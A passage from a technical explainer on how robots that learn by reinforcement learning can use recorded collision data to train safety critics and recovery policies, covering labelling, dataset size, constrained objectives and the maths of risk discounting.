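# Using offline data to reduce collisions when robots learn by online reinforcement learning

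## Why a robot collides while it learns, and what recorded data can change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and shifts towards actions that score well. Engineers use it to teach robots to walk, navigate and handle objects. When the trial and error takes place on a physical robot, which is called online training, some trials end in a collision with a wall, an object, a person or another part of the robot. One response is to record movements, including some that end in collisions, before online training begins. Engineers train a model on these recordings, called offline data, to flag dangerous actions. The model then restricts what the robot tries during online training.

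### An arm that has to reach past obstacles

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) describes one such experiment on the da Vinci Research Kit, an expensive surgical robot. Its arms are delicate, and the cables that drive them make their movements somewhat imprecise. The robot had to learn to move the tip of its arm from either of two starting points to within 2 mm of a target without touching the red 3D-printed obstacles. The learning program's only input was a small colour image from an overhead camera.

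In reinforcement learning, the state is the situation at one moment, here the positions of the arm and the obstacles, which the program has to work out from the image. An action is a small change of position that the program commands. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, usually a neural network that outputs probabilities over actions. The program receives a reward after each action. In their simulated navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues used the negative of the distance to the goal, so the reward is higher nearer the goal. The same reward would suit the arm. An episode is one attempt, and it ends when the arm reaches the target, hits something or runs out of time.

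A policy should do well over the whole episode, so training aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones discounted. Each reward shrinks by a discount factor γ for every step that it lies in the future. Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, who trained a different arm on assembly tasks, set γ to 0.99, at which a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of its face value. The value function V(s) gives the return to expect from state s onwards under a particular policy. The Q-function fixes the first action as well:

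$$Q_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right]$$

Q(s, a) is the average total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards. A program with a good estimate of Q can compare the available actions and choose the one with the highest value.

The estimate comes from transitions, each of which records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Off-policy methods can learn from transitions that another policy produced, such as an earlier version of the same network, a person with a joystick or a simple script. They store these transitions in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. This makes off-policy methods well suited to data recorded before training began.

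Early in online training, the estimates of Q are close to arbitrary for actions the robot has not tried, and the robot can improve them from experience only by trying those actions, which is called exploration. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) pointed out that common exploration rules make no attempt to avoid danger, because they either pick actions at random or assume the best about unexplored ones. Removing the randomness would not make exploration safe, because an untrained Q-function can give a bad action a high score by accident. Dodeja and colleagues describe this failure in Imitation Bootstrapped RL, a method they compared with their own, when it has no demonstrations in its replay buffer to stabilize it. When they trained the same method to insert a peg with a Franka arm, the robot twice faulted because it pressed too hard against the board,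 even though they had carefully tuned the controller beforehand.

Collisions can slow learning as well as make repairs necessary. Thananjeyan and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If it tips the carton over, it can't collect more experience until someone wipes up the milk and replaces the carton. In the da Vinci experiment, a collision also ended the episode, so the robot collected no experience beyond the obstacle it had hit. A learner that ignored collisions made no progress from the harder of the two starting positions.

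### When a collision is catastrophic

Contact is often part of the job. A gripper has to press on what it lifts, and a peg rubs against the sides of its hole. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, separate harmless contact from damage by the load on the material. Their add-on for robot simulators takes the contact forces on each part of an object and splits them in two. One component, $F_{\parallel}$, lies along the direction in which the part is accelerating and is large in an impact. The rest, $F_{\perp}$, is large when a gripper crushes something that cannot move away. The damage at each moment is

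$$d=\Lambda\,\max\left(\alpha F_{\parallel}+\beta F_{\perp}-E,\;0\right)$$

where E is the load the material can bear, α and β weight the two kinds of force, and Λ sets how fast damage builds up beyond E. Every object and the robot itself start with a health of 100. Damage subtracts from it and nothing in the formula adds to it. A soft touch therefore costs exactly zero, while a brittle object, with a low E and a high Λ, loses health quickly.

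In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) count only the failures that require a person to step in, such as a broken object, an item knocked out of reach, or an arm damaged by a blow. This test mostly agrees with the damage formula, but a block pushed off the table may be undamaged and still stop the training until somebody fetches it.

A collision is catastrophic when the robot cannot undo its consequences by itself, as when it injures a person or snaps a cable. Such collisions violate conventional reinforcement learning's assumption that a suitable policy can eventually get from any state to any other. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that this assumption fails in many applications because the learner cannot recover from some states. They also note that Moldovan and Abbeel proposed an algorithm in 2012 that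 instead requires the learner to be able to return to its safe starting state.

Experiments tend to count all constraint violations, meaning entries into any state the designers have forbidden, and not just catastrophes. On the da Vinci robot, any touch of an obstacle counted as a violation, whether or not it did harm. A drop in violations there means fewer touches, but it is only indirect evidence that fewer arms would break.

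### Maximising reward under a limit on collisions

Reward alone will not keep the arm away from obstacles. The reward is the negative distance to the target, with no term for obstacles, so the straight path looks best until the arm has hit something on it. The reward can even favour a crash. In Thananjeyan and colleagues' formulation, a violation ends the episode and every later reward counts as zero, so crashing early can score higher than continuing to collect negative rewards.

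Hence the usual practice of writing the limit on collisions separately from the reward, in what the field calls a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the ingredients above (states, actions, rewards and a discount factor) together with the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state and a distribution ρ of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a cost c, which has its own discount factor, and a limit ξ. Wachi and colleagues give one of the most popular forms as

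$$\max_\pi\; V_r^\pi(\rho)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^\pi(\rho)\le \xi$$

Here $V_r^\pi(\rho)$ is the expected return of policy π and $V_c^\pi(\rho)$ is the expected discounted sum of its costs, both averaged over the starting states. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost is at most ξ.

For collisions, the cost is 1 in a forbidden state and 0 everywhere else. If the episode ends at the first collision and the cost is not discounted, the sum of costs is either 0 or 1, and its expectation is the probability that the attempt ends in a collision. Setting ξ = 0.05 would then allow one attempt in twenty to end in a collision. If the episode continues after a collision, the expected number of visits to forbidden states is at least as large as the probability of at least one visit, so a limit on the expected number also limits the probability.

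Such a constraint bounds an average, so it permits collisions if they are rare enough. It also applies only to the final policy, so a robot could collide hundreds of times during training before the algorithm finds a policy that satisfies the limit. Wachi and colleagues list stricter versions in which the cost must stay below its limit at every step with probability 1, and they connect these with attempts to keep the learner safe during training as well as after it.

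### Learning about collisions without having them first

To stay within a limit on collisions, the program has to predict which actions cause them. On the da Vinci robot, it could not do this because it had no map of the obstacles and no exact model of how the arm responds to a command. If it had to learn both from its own experience, it would have to collide to learn what a collision is and what causes one. A penalty in the reward does not solve this problem, because the robot receives the penalty only when it collides.

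A designer can sometimes prevent collisions with a hard-coded rule. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot helicopter with a manoeuvre that overrides the policy whenever the machine gets too close to the ground. Such rules are still in use. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on purely geometric ones to keep a robot safe while it learns. They work well where the designer can list the hazards in advance and the robot can measure its distance to each. A robot that relies on camera images needs another program to locate the obstacles in them before it can apply a rule about distances. A robot can also learn in simulation, where hitting an obstacle is harmless, but Balaji and colleagues observe that most simulators do not measure the damage that the same movement would do in reality.

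Offline data supplies the examples the robot lacks. Amodei and colleagues compare buying a tiger with buying a book about tigers, and recordings, like the book, are a safer way to learn about the danger. For the da Vinci task, Thananjeyan and colleagues gave the learner 6,000 recorded transitions, of which 649 (about one in nine) contained a violation. They made the recordings by placing the arm at random and steering it towards the nearest obstacle. The recordings did not have to show the arm reaching its target.

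Collecting the data also causes collisions. Most of those 649 transitions were bumps that somebody arranged, at a time of their choosing. Collisions under supervision should be gentler and fewer than the ones an untrained policy would have on its own, and one set of recordings may serve several tasks in the same workspace. Whether offline data reduces the total depends on how many collisions happen during recording and how many the data prevents during online training. A study that reports only the collisions during online training leaves out the ones that happened during recording.

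A model trained on recordings does not replace ordinary precautions. *SafeExplorer* (2026) presents a method for reducing a robot's falls during training, tested only in simulation. The paper states that complete safety still requires hardware safety mechanisms, human supervision, emergency stops and formal validation.

### What the recordings can train

Offline data can prepare three different components, and each answers a different question.

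A collision predictor estimates how likely an action is to lead to a violation. The most important kind in this field is the safety critic, a learned function that takes a state and an action and estimates the discounted chance of a later violation under the policy the robot follows afterwards. It must be trained on recordings that contain violations. On its own, it can be used to reject an action, but it doesn't provide a better one.

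The recovery policy takes over when the estimated risk is too high and steers the robot away from danger. It does not need any information about the task.

The task policy benefits from a third kind of recording, in which the task succeeds. Training it on such recordings may reduce collisions even without a predictor, because a robot that starts out roughly competent makes fewer wild movements. Dodeja and colleagues trained a policy to copy 50 to 100 human demonstrations per task (behaviour cloning), then improved it on the robot. They saw no safety violations, while the method they compared it with had two faults. Two events on one task are too few to support much of a conclusion, and the other method had also started from a cloned policy.

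Published methods differ in which components they pretrain. Recovery RL (Thananjeyan and colleagues) pretrains the safety critic and the recovery policy, and in most of its experiments trains the task policy online from scratch. Li and colleagues pretrain all three on separate sets of demonstrations. The task policy learns from successes, the recovery policy from escapes from near-failures, and the safety critic from a mixture of successes and failures.

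Offline reinforcement learning trains a task policy on offline data alone. Offline-to-online learning trains the policy on offline data first, then improves it through online training. A method that uses offline data only to predict collisions does neither, even if it relies heavily on that data.

All three components are vulnerable to distribution shift, the difference between the states and actions in the offline data and those the robot meets during online training. Amodei and colleagues describe this as training a model on one distribution, p₀, and then using it on another, p*. The model may perform badly on p* and, worse, the failure may go unnoticed. They warn that a safety check that depends on a trained model can fail silently in this way.

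As a robot learns, the situations it encounters inevitably shift away from those in its recorded data. Recordings of an arm moving toward the nearest obstacle cover the approaches to obstacles thoroughly but much of the remaining space thinly, and the task policy may move into that space as it changes to earn more reward. Thananjeyan and colleagues took a small precaution against this on the da Vinci robot by starting their recordings from the left and right sides of the workspace with equal probability. The shift also affects pretrained task policies. Li and colleagues note that performance often collapses when such a policy is trained further with a standard off-policy method.

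### From a named problem to a learned critic

The phrase "safe exploration" is older than the current methods. *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing* (2025) cites a 2008 conference paper titled "Safe exploration for reinforcement learning". Amodei and colleagues brought the problem wider attention in 2016 by listing it among five concrete problems in AI safety, along with robustness to distribution shift. They said safe exploration was already arguably the most studied of the five.

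Learned safety critics appeared in 2020. Srinivasan and colleagues trained one to estimate the probability of a future safety violation under the current policy, and used the estimate to change the task policy's objective. Thananjeyan and colleagues used the same kind of critic to decide when a separate recovery policy should take control. They name Srinivasan and colleagues' work as the closest to their own among methods that optimise safety and reward together.

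Applying the idea takes five steps, which must be done in order. First, the engineer produces collisions on purpose or finds them in old logs, and labels them. Second, the engineer trains the safety critic on the labelled transitions so that it can score actions it has not seen. Third, the engineer chooses the score at which the robot rejects the task policy's action, and what the robot does instead. Fourth, the robot starts training online with a new or pretrained task policy. Finally, the engineer checks what can be guaranteed about collisions during that training, and how many collisions the recordings prevented.

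## Collecting and labelling collision data before training

A safety critic learns from transitions labelled 1 if the robot is in a forbidden state and 0 otherwise. Before recording anything, the engineer has to define which states to label 1. This takes some thought because the task often involves touching things, and a real robot's sensors do not always register a touch.

### Defining the label

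A simulator tracks the position of every object, so the simplest label is contact. In their simulated navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues counted a violation whenever the robot hit an obstacle, a wall or the edge of the workspace. In their Object Extraction task, a gripper has to touch a red block to pull it out from among several others, so they instead counted a violation when any object tilted by 15 degrees or more.

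Collisions were harder to label on the physical da Vinci robot. Its cables make its reported tip position slightly inaccurate, and the overhead image is only 48 by 64 pixels. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to classify whether the arm was in collision from its motor current and joint position. A motor usually draws more current when it pushes against an obstacle than when it moves freely. Such a classifier will sometimes label a collision as safe or harmless space as dangerous, and the safety critic learns these errors. If the same classifier also counts violations during online training, it will probably miss the same collisions, and the error won't be visible in the final count.

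A second experiment on the same robot used an invisible stay-out zone in the centre of the workspace instead of obstacles. The label then depended only on the position of the tip, and entering the zone damaged nothing. An engineer could protect a delicate arm by drawing a zone slightly larger than a real obstacle, although this would also forbid some safe space.

When a robot has to keep touching its surroundings, collisions can be labelled using a force limit. In *SRL-VIC*, Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2024) trained an arm to push a peg through a maze without vision, as a model of laying cables inside walls. The robot finds its way by touching the maze walls, so only contact above a set force counts as a violation. The paper does not give this limit, which matters because too low a limit would label ordinary rubbing as a violation and too high a limit would label hard blows as safe.

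Li and colleagues count only failures that require a person to step in. In one task the failure is a ball rolling out of bounds, and in another it is an object hitting a wall, so detecting failures requires knowing where the objects are. On the real robot, they tracked objects with a camera and an object detector about five times a second. That is fast enough to catch a ball rolling out of bounds, but the system could miss a light tap against a wall if it happened between two frames.

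### Force limits, and what a binary label leaves out

If the robot might hit a person, the force limit should be based on evidence about injuries. The current standard for integrating industrial robots into workplaces is the second edition of ISO 10218-2, published in February (ISO, 2025). According to The Robot Report, the revised ISO 10218 includes the requirements for robots that share a space with people, which used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066.

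The standard contains both force limits and pressure limits, according to the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions, so an engineer cannot adopt a single number of newtons as a threshold. Force limits usually matter when a large surface makes contact, such as the robot's arm or a padded cover, while pressure limits matter for sharp edges on a tool or workpiece, which can injure at a modest force.

The type of contact matters too. In a quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part and the person cannot pull away. In a transient contact, the robot pushes the person, who can recoil. These roughly match the crushing and impact forces, respectively, in Balaji and colleagues' damage formula. The definitions that Certifico reproduces also include a model that divides the body into segments, each with its own biomechanical properties. Measuring these contacts takes special equipment, and a separate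 specification, ISO/PAS 5672, covers the test methods (ISO, 2023).

A force sensor like the one in SRL-VIC measures total force but not the area over which it acts, so it could help check a force limit but cannot show whether a sharp corner has exceeded a pressure limit. The ISO limits also protect only people and don't specify how hard a robot may press on a vase or its own cables.

A binary label does not distinguish a contact just above the threshold from a crash far above it, wherever the engineer sets the threshold. A safety critic trained on such labels estimates how likely a violation is, but not how severe it would be. Suppose one action has a 30% chance of brushing a foam block and another has a 10% chance of snapping a cable. If both events are labelled 1 and would happen equally soon, the critic rates the second action as safer. Thananjeyan and colleagues chose binary labels because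 they are easier to provide than graded costs. An engineer who also stores the raw force readings can at least change the threshold later without repeating the collisions.

### Where the recordings come from

The easiest way to produce collisions is with a short script that drives the robot into things. Thananjeyan and colleagues collected the data for all their navigation tasks, as they did for the da Vinci robot, by steering towards the nearest obstacle. The script needs the obstacles' positions, even though the learner does not. It also drives the robot straight at each obstacle, so the data include few collisions at other angles, such as when a robot clips a corner on its way somewhere else.

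Zhang, Solak and colleagues collected data in simulation without aiming the robot at the walls. The robot moved to one of six preset points in the maze, with noise added to the coordinates, and then made a move of random size in a random direction. Only 185 of the 40,018 recorded transitions contained a violation. The 30 mm wide peg had 10 mm of room on either side when centred in the 50 mm channel, and a command could shift it by up to 30 mm along each axis. Contact was therefore probably common, but few contacts exceeded the force limit.

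Another approach is to add noise to a competent controller. For Object Extraction, Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned a simple controller to guide the gripper to the red block and added random noise once the gripper was close, which made it likely to topple something. These collisions resemble those a clumsy learner would cause near the red block, but the recordings contain few examples of the gripper knocking a block over on the way there.

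Li and colleagues disturbed their pretrained task policy in the same way in simulation and kept the runs that failed. Online training starts from that policy and adds exploration, so the recorded failures should resemble those that occur early in training. The resemblance will probably fade as training changes the policy.

On their real Franka arm, Li and colleagues had a person steer the robot by remote control into failures it seemed likely to meet on its own. They recorded 40 to 80 trajectories of successes, recoveries and failures. Each kind took 10 to 20 minutes to record, for a total of 30 to 60 minutes of human effort per task. The operator has to repeat this for each new task, and the recordings contain only the failures the operator thought of. In one task, Li and colleagues assumed the object was fragile and counted a bump against the wall as a breakage, so they didn't have to break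 anything. Other engineers could save money by doing the same.

Using logs from earlier work requires no new collisions. Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that the offline data can come from other tasks, so a robot's accidents in those tasks could be used, but they did not test this. The closest evidence is in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). A dead end is a state from which no policy can avoid a violation, such as when a car is already too close to a wall to stop in time.

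The researchers began with a million transitions from the replay buffer of a simulated robot that had trained with Soft Actor-Critic, a common off-policy algorithm. The failures in the buffer were too alike, so they added another million transitions in which the robot acted at random. From these two million, they kept only the 100 transitions before each violation, because the rest had little to do with safety.

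Filling a replay buffer of this sort takes many collisions. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained the same algorithm without constraints as a baseline, it caused between 1,642 and 31,450 violations, depending on the environment. Using old logs requires no new collisions, but only because the collisions happened when the logs were recorded.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) tried to collect collision data without scripts or operators. They trained a simulated point robot to learn four distinct behaviours by rewarding it for variety and for covering the space around its goal. When the robot started from random positions, all four behaviours produced collisions with a block in its path, and the program sorted the runs by outcome. The training took 4 million steps, which on a physical robot would probably cause far more collisions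 than any script would. It also needed an explicit penalty for collisions, because the robot otherwise got trapped against the block. The method replaces the hand-written controller, but someone still has to define the collision label first.

Most of these recordings come from simulation, where collisions use only computing time. Their bias then comes from the simulated physics. Zhang, Solak and colleagues had to split their maze into 128 convex pieces because their simulator, MuJoCo, supports only convex shapes. When they transferred the first trained policy to a real arm, it got stuck in one of five trials, which they attributed to differences in dynamics and imprecise force readings in simulation. Their collision labels also depend on force, so the simulated labels are imprecise too. Labels based on position should transfer better if the real obstacles are in the same places as the simulated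 ones.

### How much data, and how many failures

The datasets differ widely in size and in the share of transitions that contain a violation.

| Study | Task | Size of dataset | Violating transitions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | Navigation 1 | 8,000 transitions | 455 | 5.7% |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | Navigation 2 | 8,000 transitions | 778 | 9.7% |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | Maze | 10,000 transitions | 1,163 | 11.6% |
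| Thananjeyan and colleagues | Maze seen through images | 20,000 transitions | 3,466 | 17.3% |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | Object Extraction | 20,000 transitions | 363 | 1.8% |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | Object Extraction with a moving obstacle | 20,000 transitions | 896 | 4.5% |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | Physical da Vinci robot | 6,000 transitions | 649 | 10.8% |
| Zhang, Solak and colleagues | Maze by touch | 40,018 transitions | 185 | 0.5% |
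| Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | Five simulated navigation tasks | 2 million transitions before filtering | not reported | not reported |
| Li and colleagues | Four simulated manipulation tasks | 20,000 to 200,000 failure sequences, plus 20 task and 120 recovery trajectories | not reported | not reported |
| Li and colleagues | Three real manipulation tasks | 40 to 80 trajectories | not reported | not reported |
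| Quessy and colleagues | Point robot and block | 200 trajectories | not reported | half of the trajectories |

One collision can produce several violating transitions. An arm that stays pressed against an obstacle for ten steps can produce ten, and a toppled block can keep adding more until somebody resets it. The 649 violating transitions from the da Vinci robot are therefore an upper limit on the number of collisions, which Thananjeyan and colleagues do not report.

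The share of transitions that count as violations depends on how they are labelled as well as how they are collected. On the da Vinci robot, where a script aimed at obstacles and every touch counted, about one transition in nine was a violation. In SRL-VIC, where the robot moved at random and contact counted only above a force limit, the share was about one in 216. Zhang, Solak and colleagues trained SRL-VIC on batches of 256 transitions, so an average batch contained about one violation. SRL-VIC still had fewer violations during online training than the same controller without a safety critic.

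Only Thananjeyan and colleagues directly tested how much data Recovery RL needs. On Object Extraction, they pretrained the safety critic and the recovery policy on smaller and smaller datasets. Recovery RL still performed well with 1,000 transitions instead of 20,000, and became significantly worse only with fewer than 1,000. If the smaller datasets had the same share of violations as the full one, the 1,000 transitions included about 18 violations.

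This is encouraging for anyone who has to produce collisions on real hardware, but the test covered only one simulated task. Recovery RL also keeps updating the safety critic online, so later experience can fill some of the gaps in a small dataset. Every version of the dataset came from the same noisy controller, so the kinds of failure stayed much the same as the amount of data changed.

### Why variety matters more than size

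A safety critic's estimates are most reliable near the transitions in its training data. Ten thousand recordings of an arm hitting the left side of an obstacle make the estimate for that side very precise but add almost nothing about the right side, so one recording from the right would help more than another thousand from the left. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore recommend offline data with many different kinds of constraint violations.

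The replay buffer in the dead-ends study held a million transitions, 50 times as many as the largest dataset in Recovery RL, yet the failures in it resembled each other. This is to be expected, since a learner that settles into a habit tends to fail in the same few ways. Random actions break the habit, but a robot that jitters at random may not travel far, so its failures could cluster around its starting points. A simple remedy is to vary where the recordings start, as Thananjeyan and colleagues did in their navigation tasks and Quessy and colleagues did when they recorded violations. The noise that Zhang, Solak and colleagues added to their six preset points served the same purpose.

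Quessy and colleagues compared three datasets of 200 demonstrations each for a point robot that has to steer around a block. Hand-written controllers produced all of the first dataset. In the second, the collisions came from a controller and the successful runs from a learned policy. The third came entirely from learned behaviours and was the most varied. The robot trained on the controllers' data was the first to learn to reach the goal, partly because the learned behaviours had trouble stopping there. But after 50 episodes of online training, the robot with the most varied data classified a larger region as safe.

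Quessy and colleagues conclude that varied data makes exploration safer, but their evidence consists of learning curves for the return and maps of what the networks had learned, neither of which measures collisions. A larger region marked as safe is an improvement only if the region is safe, which they could have tested directly by counting violations for each dataset. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that varied data lets the robot explore more widely but leads to a slower start.

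### When the recordings contain few failures or none

A safety critic cannot learn where the danger lies from collision-free recordings alone. If every label is 0, a critic that predicts zero risk everywhere fits the data perfectly, and it will approve any action. The recordings are still useful for learning how the robot moves in response to commands, which some recovery policies need for planning. If the recordings include positions, an engineer could also draw a stay-out zone around each obstacle and relabel the near misses as violations.

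Other methods learn from successes instead. They construct a safe set, roughly the states from which the robot has already finished its task, and plan each movement so that the robot can get back to it. A robot that learns only from successes has to stay closer to what it has already done. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that Recovery RL learns a larger safe set than earlier methods of this kind, which start from demonstrations that satisfy the constraints, and that it does not need demonstrations of the task.

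Quessy and colleagues studied how a safe-set method performs when demonstrations are scarce. Their version also trains a collision predictor, so it needs examples of collisions as well as successes. The experiments tested the effect of having few demonstrations, but not of having no collision examples. In the simplest task, a point robot steers around a block using images as input, and it earned no reward with fewer than 125 demonstrations. In a second task, where the robot passes through a narrow pipe between two chambers, it needed at least 50. In a third, the robot controlled its acceleration but could not observe its speed, and even the largest number of demonstrations they tried was not enough.

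The robot failed in these cases by becoming too cautious. With few demonstrations, the initial policy often missed the goal. Each miss counted as evidence that the states along the way did not lead to success, so the safe set shrank and the next attempt was more cautious. Eventually the robot predicted that every move would be unsafe and stayed at its starting position.

Their remedy, optimistic forgetting, deletes the most recent 25 episodes from the replay buffer if the robot's return over that period falls below a set minimum. This prevents a run of bad attempts from outweighing the original demonstrations. With it, the robot in the first task learned from as few as 25 demonstrations, and the robot in the third task succeeded with 125. The method assumes that the offline data includes some successful runs. A deleted episode may also contain a collision, and the collision predictor then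 loses that example for all later updates.

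## Training a collision predictor from recorded data

A recorded transition shows only whether the robot was in collision at one moment. Because a moving robot takes time to stop or turn, the predictor has to estimate whether an action that looks harmless now will lead to a collision several steps later, which depends on what the robot does in between.

### The safety critic's equation

Thananjeyan and colleagues define the risk of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ as a discounted sum of the collision labels that follow:

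$$Q_{\text{risk}}^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,k}\,c_{t+k}\;\middle|\;s_t,a_t\right]$$

$c_{t+k}$ is the collision label k steps from now. The risk discount γ_risk reduces a violation's contribution for each step it lies in the future. The expectation averages over randomness in the robot's movements and in policy π's actions.

The sum runs over a whole episode, but the recordings consist of single transitions, so the critic needs a version that links one step to the next. The first term of the sum is $c_t$. Every other term contains at least one factor of γ_risk, and taking that factor out leaves the same sum started one step later, which is the risk of the next state and action. The episode ends at a violation, so if $c_t$ is 1, nothing can follow. Multiplying the remainder by $(1-c_t)$ removes it in that case. Writing Q for the risk, and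 $s'$ and $a'$ for the next state and action, gives

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=c_t+\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,(1-c_t)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

A robot already in a forbidden state has a risk of 1. Otherwise, its risk is γ_risk times the average risk at the next step. The action affects risk only through the next step, because the robot cannot change its current state.

### When the value is a probability

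Let $p_k$ be the probability that the first violation comes exactly $k$ steps from now. At most one label in an episode can be 1, so the risk equals $p_0+\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,p_1+\gamma_{\text{risk}}^2\,p_2+\dots$. When $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=1$, the sum is the probability that the robot ever violates the constraint, as it was for undiscounted costs in episodes that end at the first collision.

With γ_risk below 1, the value is lower than the probability of a future violation, and the same value can correspond to quite different risks. At γ_risk = 0.65, a value of 0.2 could mean a 31% chance of a collision at the next step, a 47% chance of one in two steps or a 73% chance of one in three. Setting the risk threshold at 0.2 therefore does not limit the probability of a collision to 20%.

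Setting γ_risk to 1 would make the critic's outputs easier to interpret but the critic harder to train. Away from collisions, the equation would then require only that each value equal the average value at the next step. In a task where the robot could continue safely forever, both the correct critic and one that outputs 1 everywhere would satisfy it. Setting γ_risk below 1 rules out this false solution. With γ_risk at 0.65, for example, a constant output would have to equal 0.65 times itself, which is possible only if it is zero.

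Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted pretrained critics for the navigation tasks and found that a higher γ_risk made the estimates rise more gradually towards an obstacle, which gives earlier warning. When they raised γ_risk too far, high estimates covered so much of the workspace that safe and unsafe states were hard to tell apart.

### How many steps of warning the robot gets

If the robot is certain to collide in k steps, its risk is γ_risk to the power k. In the Navigation 2 task, Thananjeyan and colleagues used γ_risk = 0.65 and a risk threshold of 0.2. The risk is then 0.65 one step before the collision, 0.42 two steps before, 0.27 three steps before and 0.18 four steps before. It therefore exceeds the threshold at most three steps before the collision, even if the collision was already certain earlier.

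Most collisions are not certain. Suppose the robot is three steps from a wall and about to move forward, that it moves forward again with probability 0.5 at each later step, and that turning away once avoids the wall. It reaches the wall only if it moves forward twice more, which has a probability of 0.25. This lowers the risk value from 0.275, its value for a certain collision, to 0.069, which is too low to trigger the alarm. If the robot does move forward and proposes to do so again, the risk value is 0.211, just above the threshold. If the probability of continuing were 0.4, the risk value two steps from the wall would be 0.169, and the alarm would come only at the last step.

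The same calculation gives the maximum warning in the other tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned the two settings separately for two kinds of recovery policy. The table uses the settings for the kind that outputs an action directly instead of planning ahead.

| Task | γ_risk | Threshold | Earliest alarm for a certain collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5 steps |
| Navigation 2 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 3 steps |
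| Maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 steps |
| Maze seen through images | 0.65 | 0.1 | 5 steps |
| Object Extraction | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 steps |
| Object Extraction with a moving obstacle | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 steps |
| Physical da Vinci robot | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps |

Whether three steps are enough depends on how fast the robot moves and how often it chooses an action. Thananjeyan and colleagues give neither figure for Navigation 2. In another study, *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025), for example, a simulated car drives at a constant 1 m/s and chooses a new steering command every 0.05 s, so it travels 15 cm in three steps, or 0.15 s.

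A robot moving at 1 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 0.5 s and 25 cm to stop. With 15 cm of warning, it would still hit the obstacle at about 0.6 m/s. The simulated car cannot brake, and because it turns by at most 1.25 radians per second, its tightest circle has a radius of 0.8 m. To steer around an obstacle of radius 0.5 m straight ahead, it has to start turning about 52 cm, or 11 steps, before the obstacle. At γ_risk = 0.65, a collision that is certain to happen in 11 steps has a value below 0.01. With an alarm threshold of 0.2, the engineer would have to raise γ_risk to about 0.87 to get the alarm in time.

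The control rate matters as much as the speed. If the braking robot chose an action only ten times a second, a three-step warning would give it 30 cm to stop, which is enough. Doubling the rate halves the warning time unless the engineer also replaces γ_risk with its square root, for example changing 0.65 to 0.81. Settings copied from one robot to another can therefore fail even if the critic is perfectly accurate.

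### Training the critic on recorded transitions

The critic is a neural network with adjustable parameters φ. Thananjeyan and colleagues train it to satisfy the equation on the recorded transitions by minimising

$$J(\phi)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\hat Q_\phi(s_t,a_t)-\left(c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a_{t+1}\sim\pi}\left[\hat Q_\phi(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right]\right)\right)^2$$

The first term, $\hat Q_\phi(s_t,a_t)$, is the network's current estimate. The large inner bracket is the target, the value the equation requires. Squaring the difference penalises estimates that are too high or too low, and the factor of one half only simplifies the derivative.

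For a state in violation, the target is 1, taken from the label. For any other state, the target is computed from the critic's own estimate at the next step, so high estimates spread backwards from a collision to the states before it. Once the critic outputs 1 for the collision, the target one step earlier becomes 0.65, and once it has learned that, the target two steps earlier becomes 0.42. Thananjeyan and colleagues update the critic 10,000 times before online training, so the estimates have many updates in which to spread.

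Because the targets depend on the network, they shift whenever it changes, which can make training unstable. The targets are therefore computed with a second copy of the network, called a target network, whose parameters slowly follow the main network's. In most tasks, each update moves them 0.5% of the way toward the main network's parameters. A final function called a sigmoid keeps every output between 0 and 1.

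The loss takes the next action $a_{t+1}$ from policy π rather than from the script that collected the data. The network therefore learns where the obstacles are from the script's collisions, but predicts how likely the robot is to hit them when it follows π. This matters for the da Vinci data, because the script steered the arm at the nearest obstacle. An ordinary classifier, trained on whether each recorded run later ended in a collision, would have failed on this data because nearly every transition would be labeled dangerous, including those where the arm could easily have turned away.

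### Low estimates for actions missing from the data

The drawback of taking the next action from the policy is that the policy may choose an action that nobody recorded in that state. The network extrapolates its output for such an action from what it learned about other states and actions, and no recorded transition can correct that output if it is wrong.

Suppose the recordings show an arm moving towards an obstacle from the left but never sliding down along its edge. The network might output a risk of 0.02 for the slide when the true value is 0.6. If the policy tends to slide, that 0.02 enters the training target for the previous step, so the network learns a low risk for a recorded action that leads into danger. The loss can then fall to almost zero while the estimates remain wrong.

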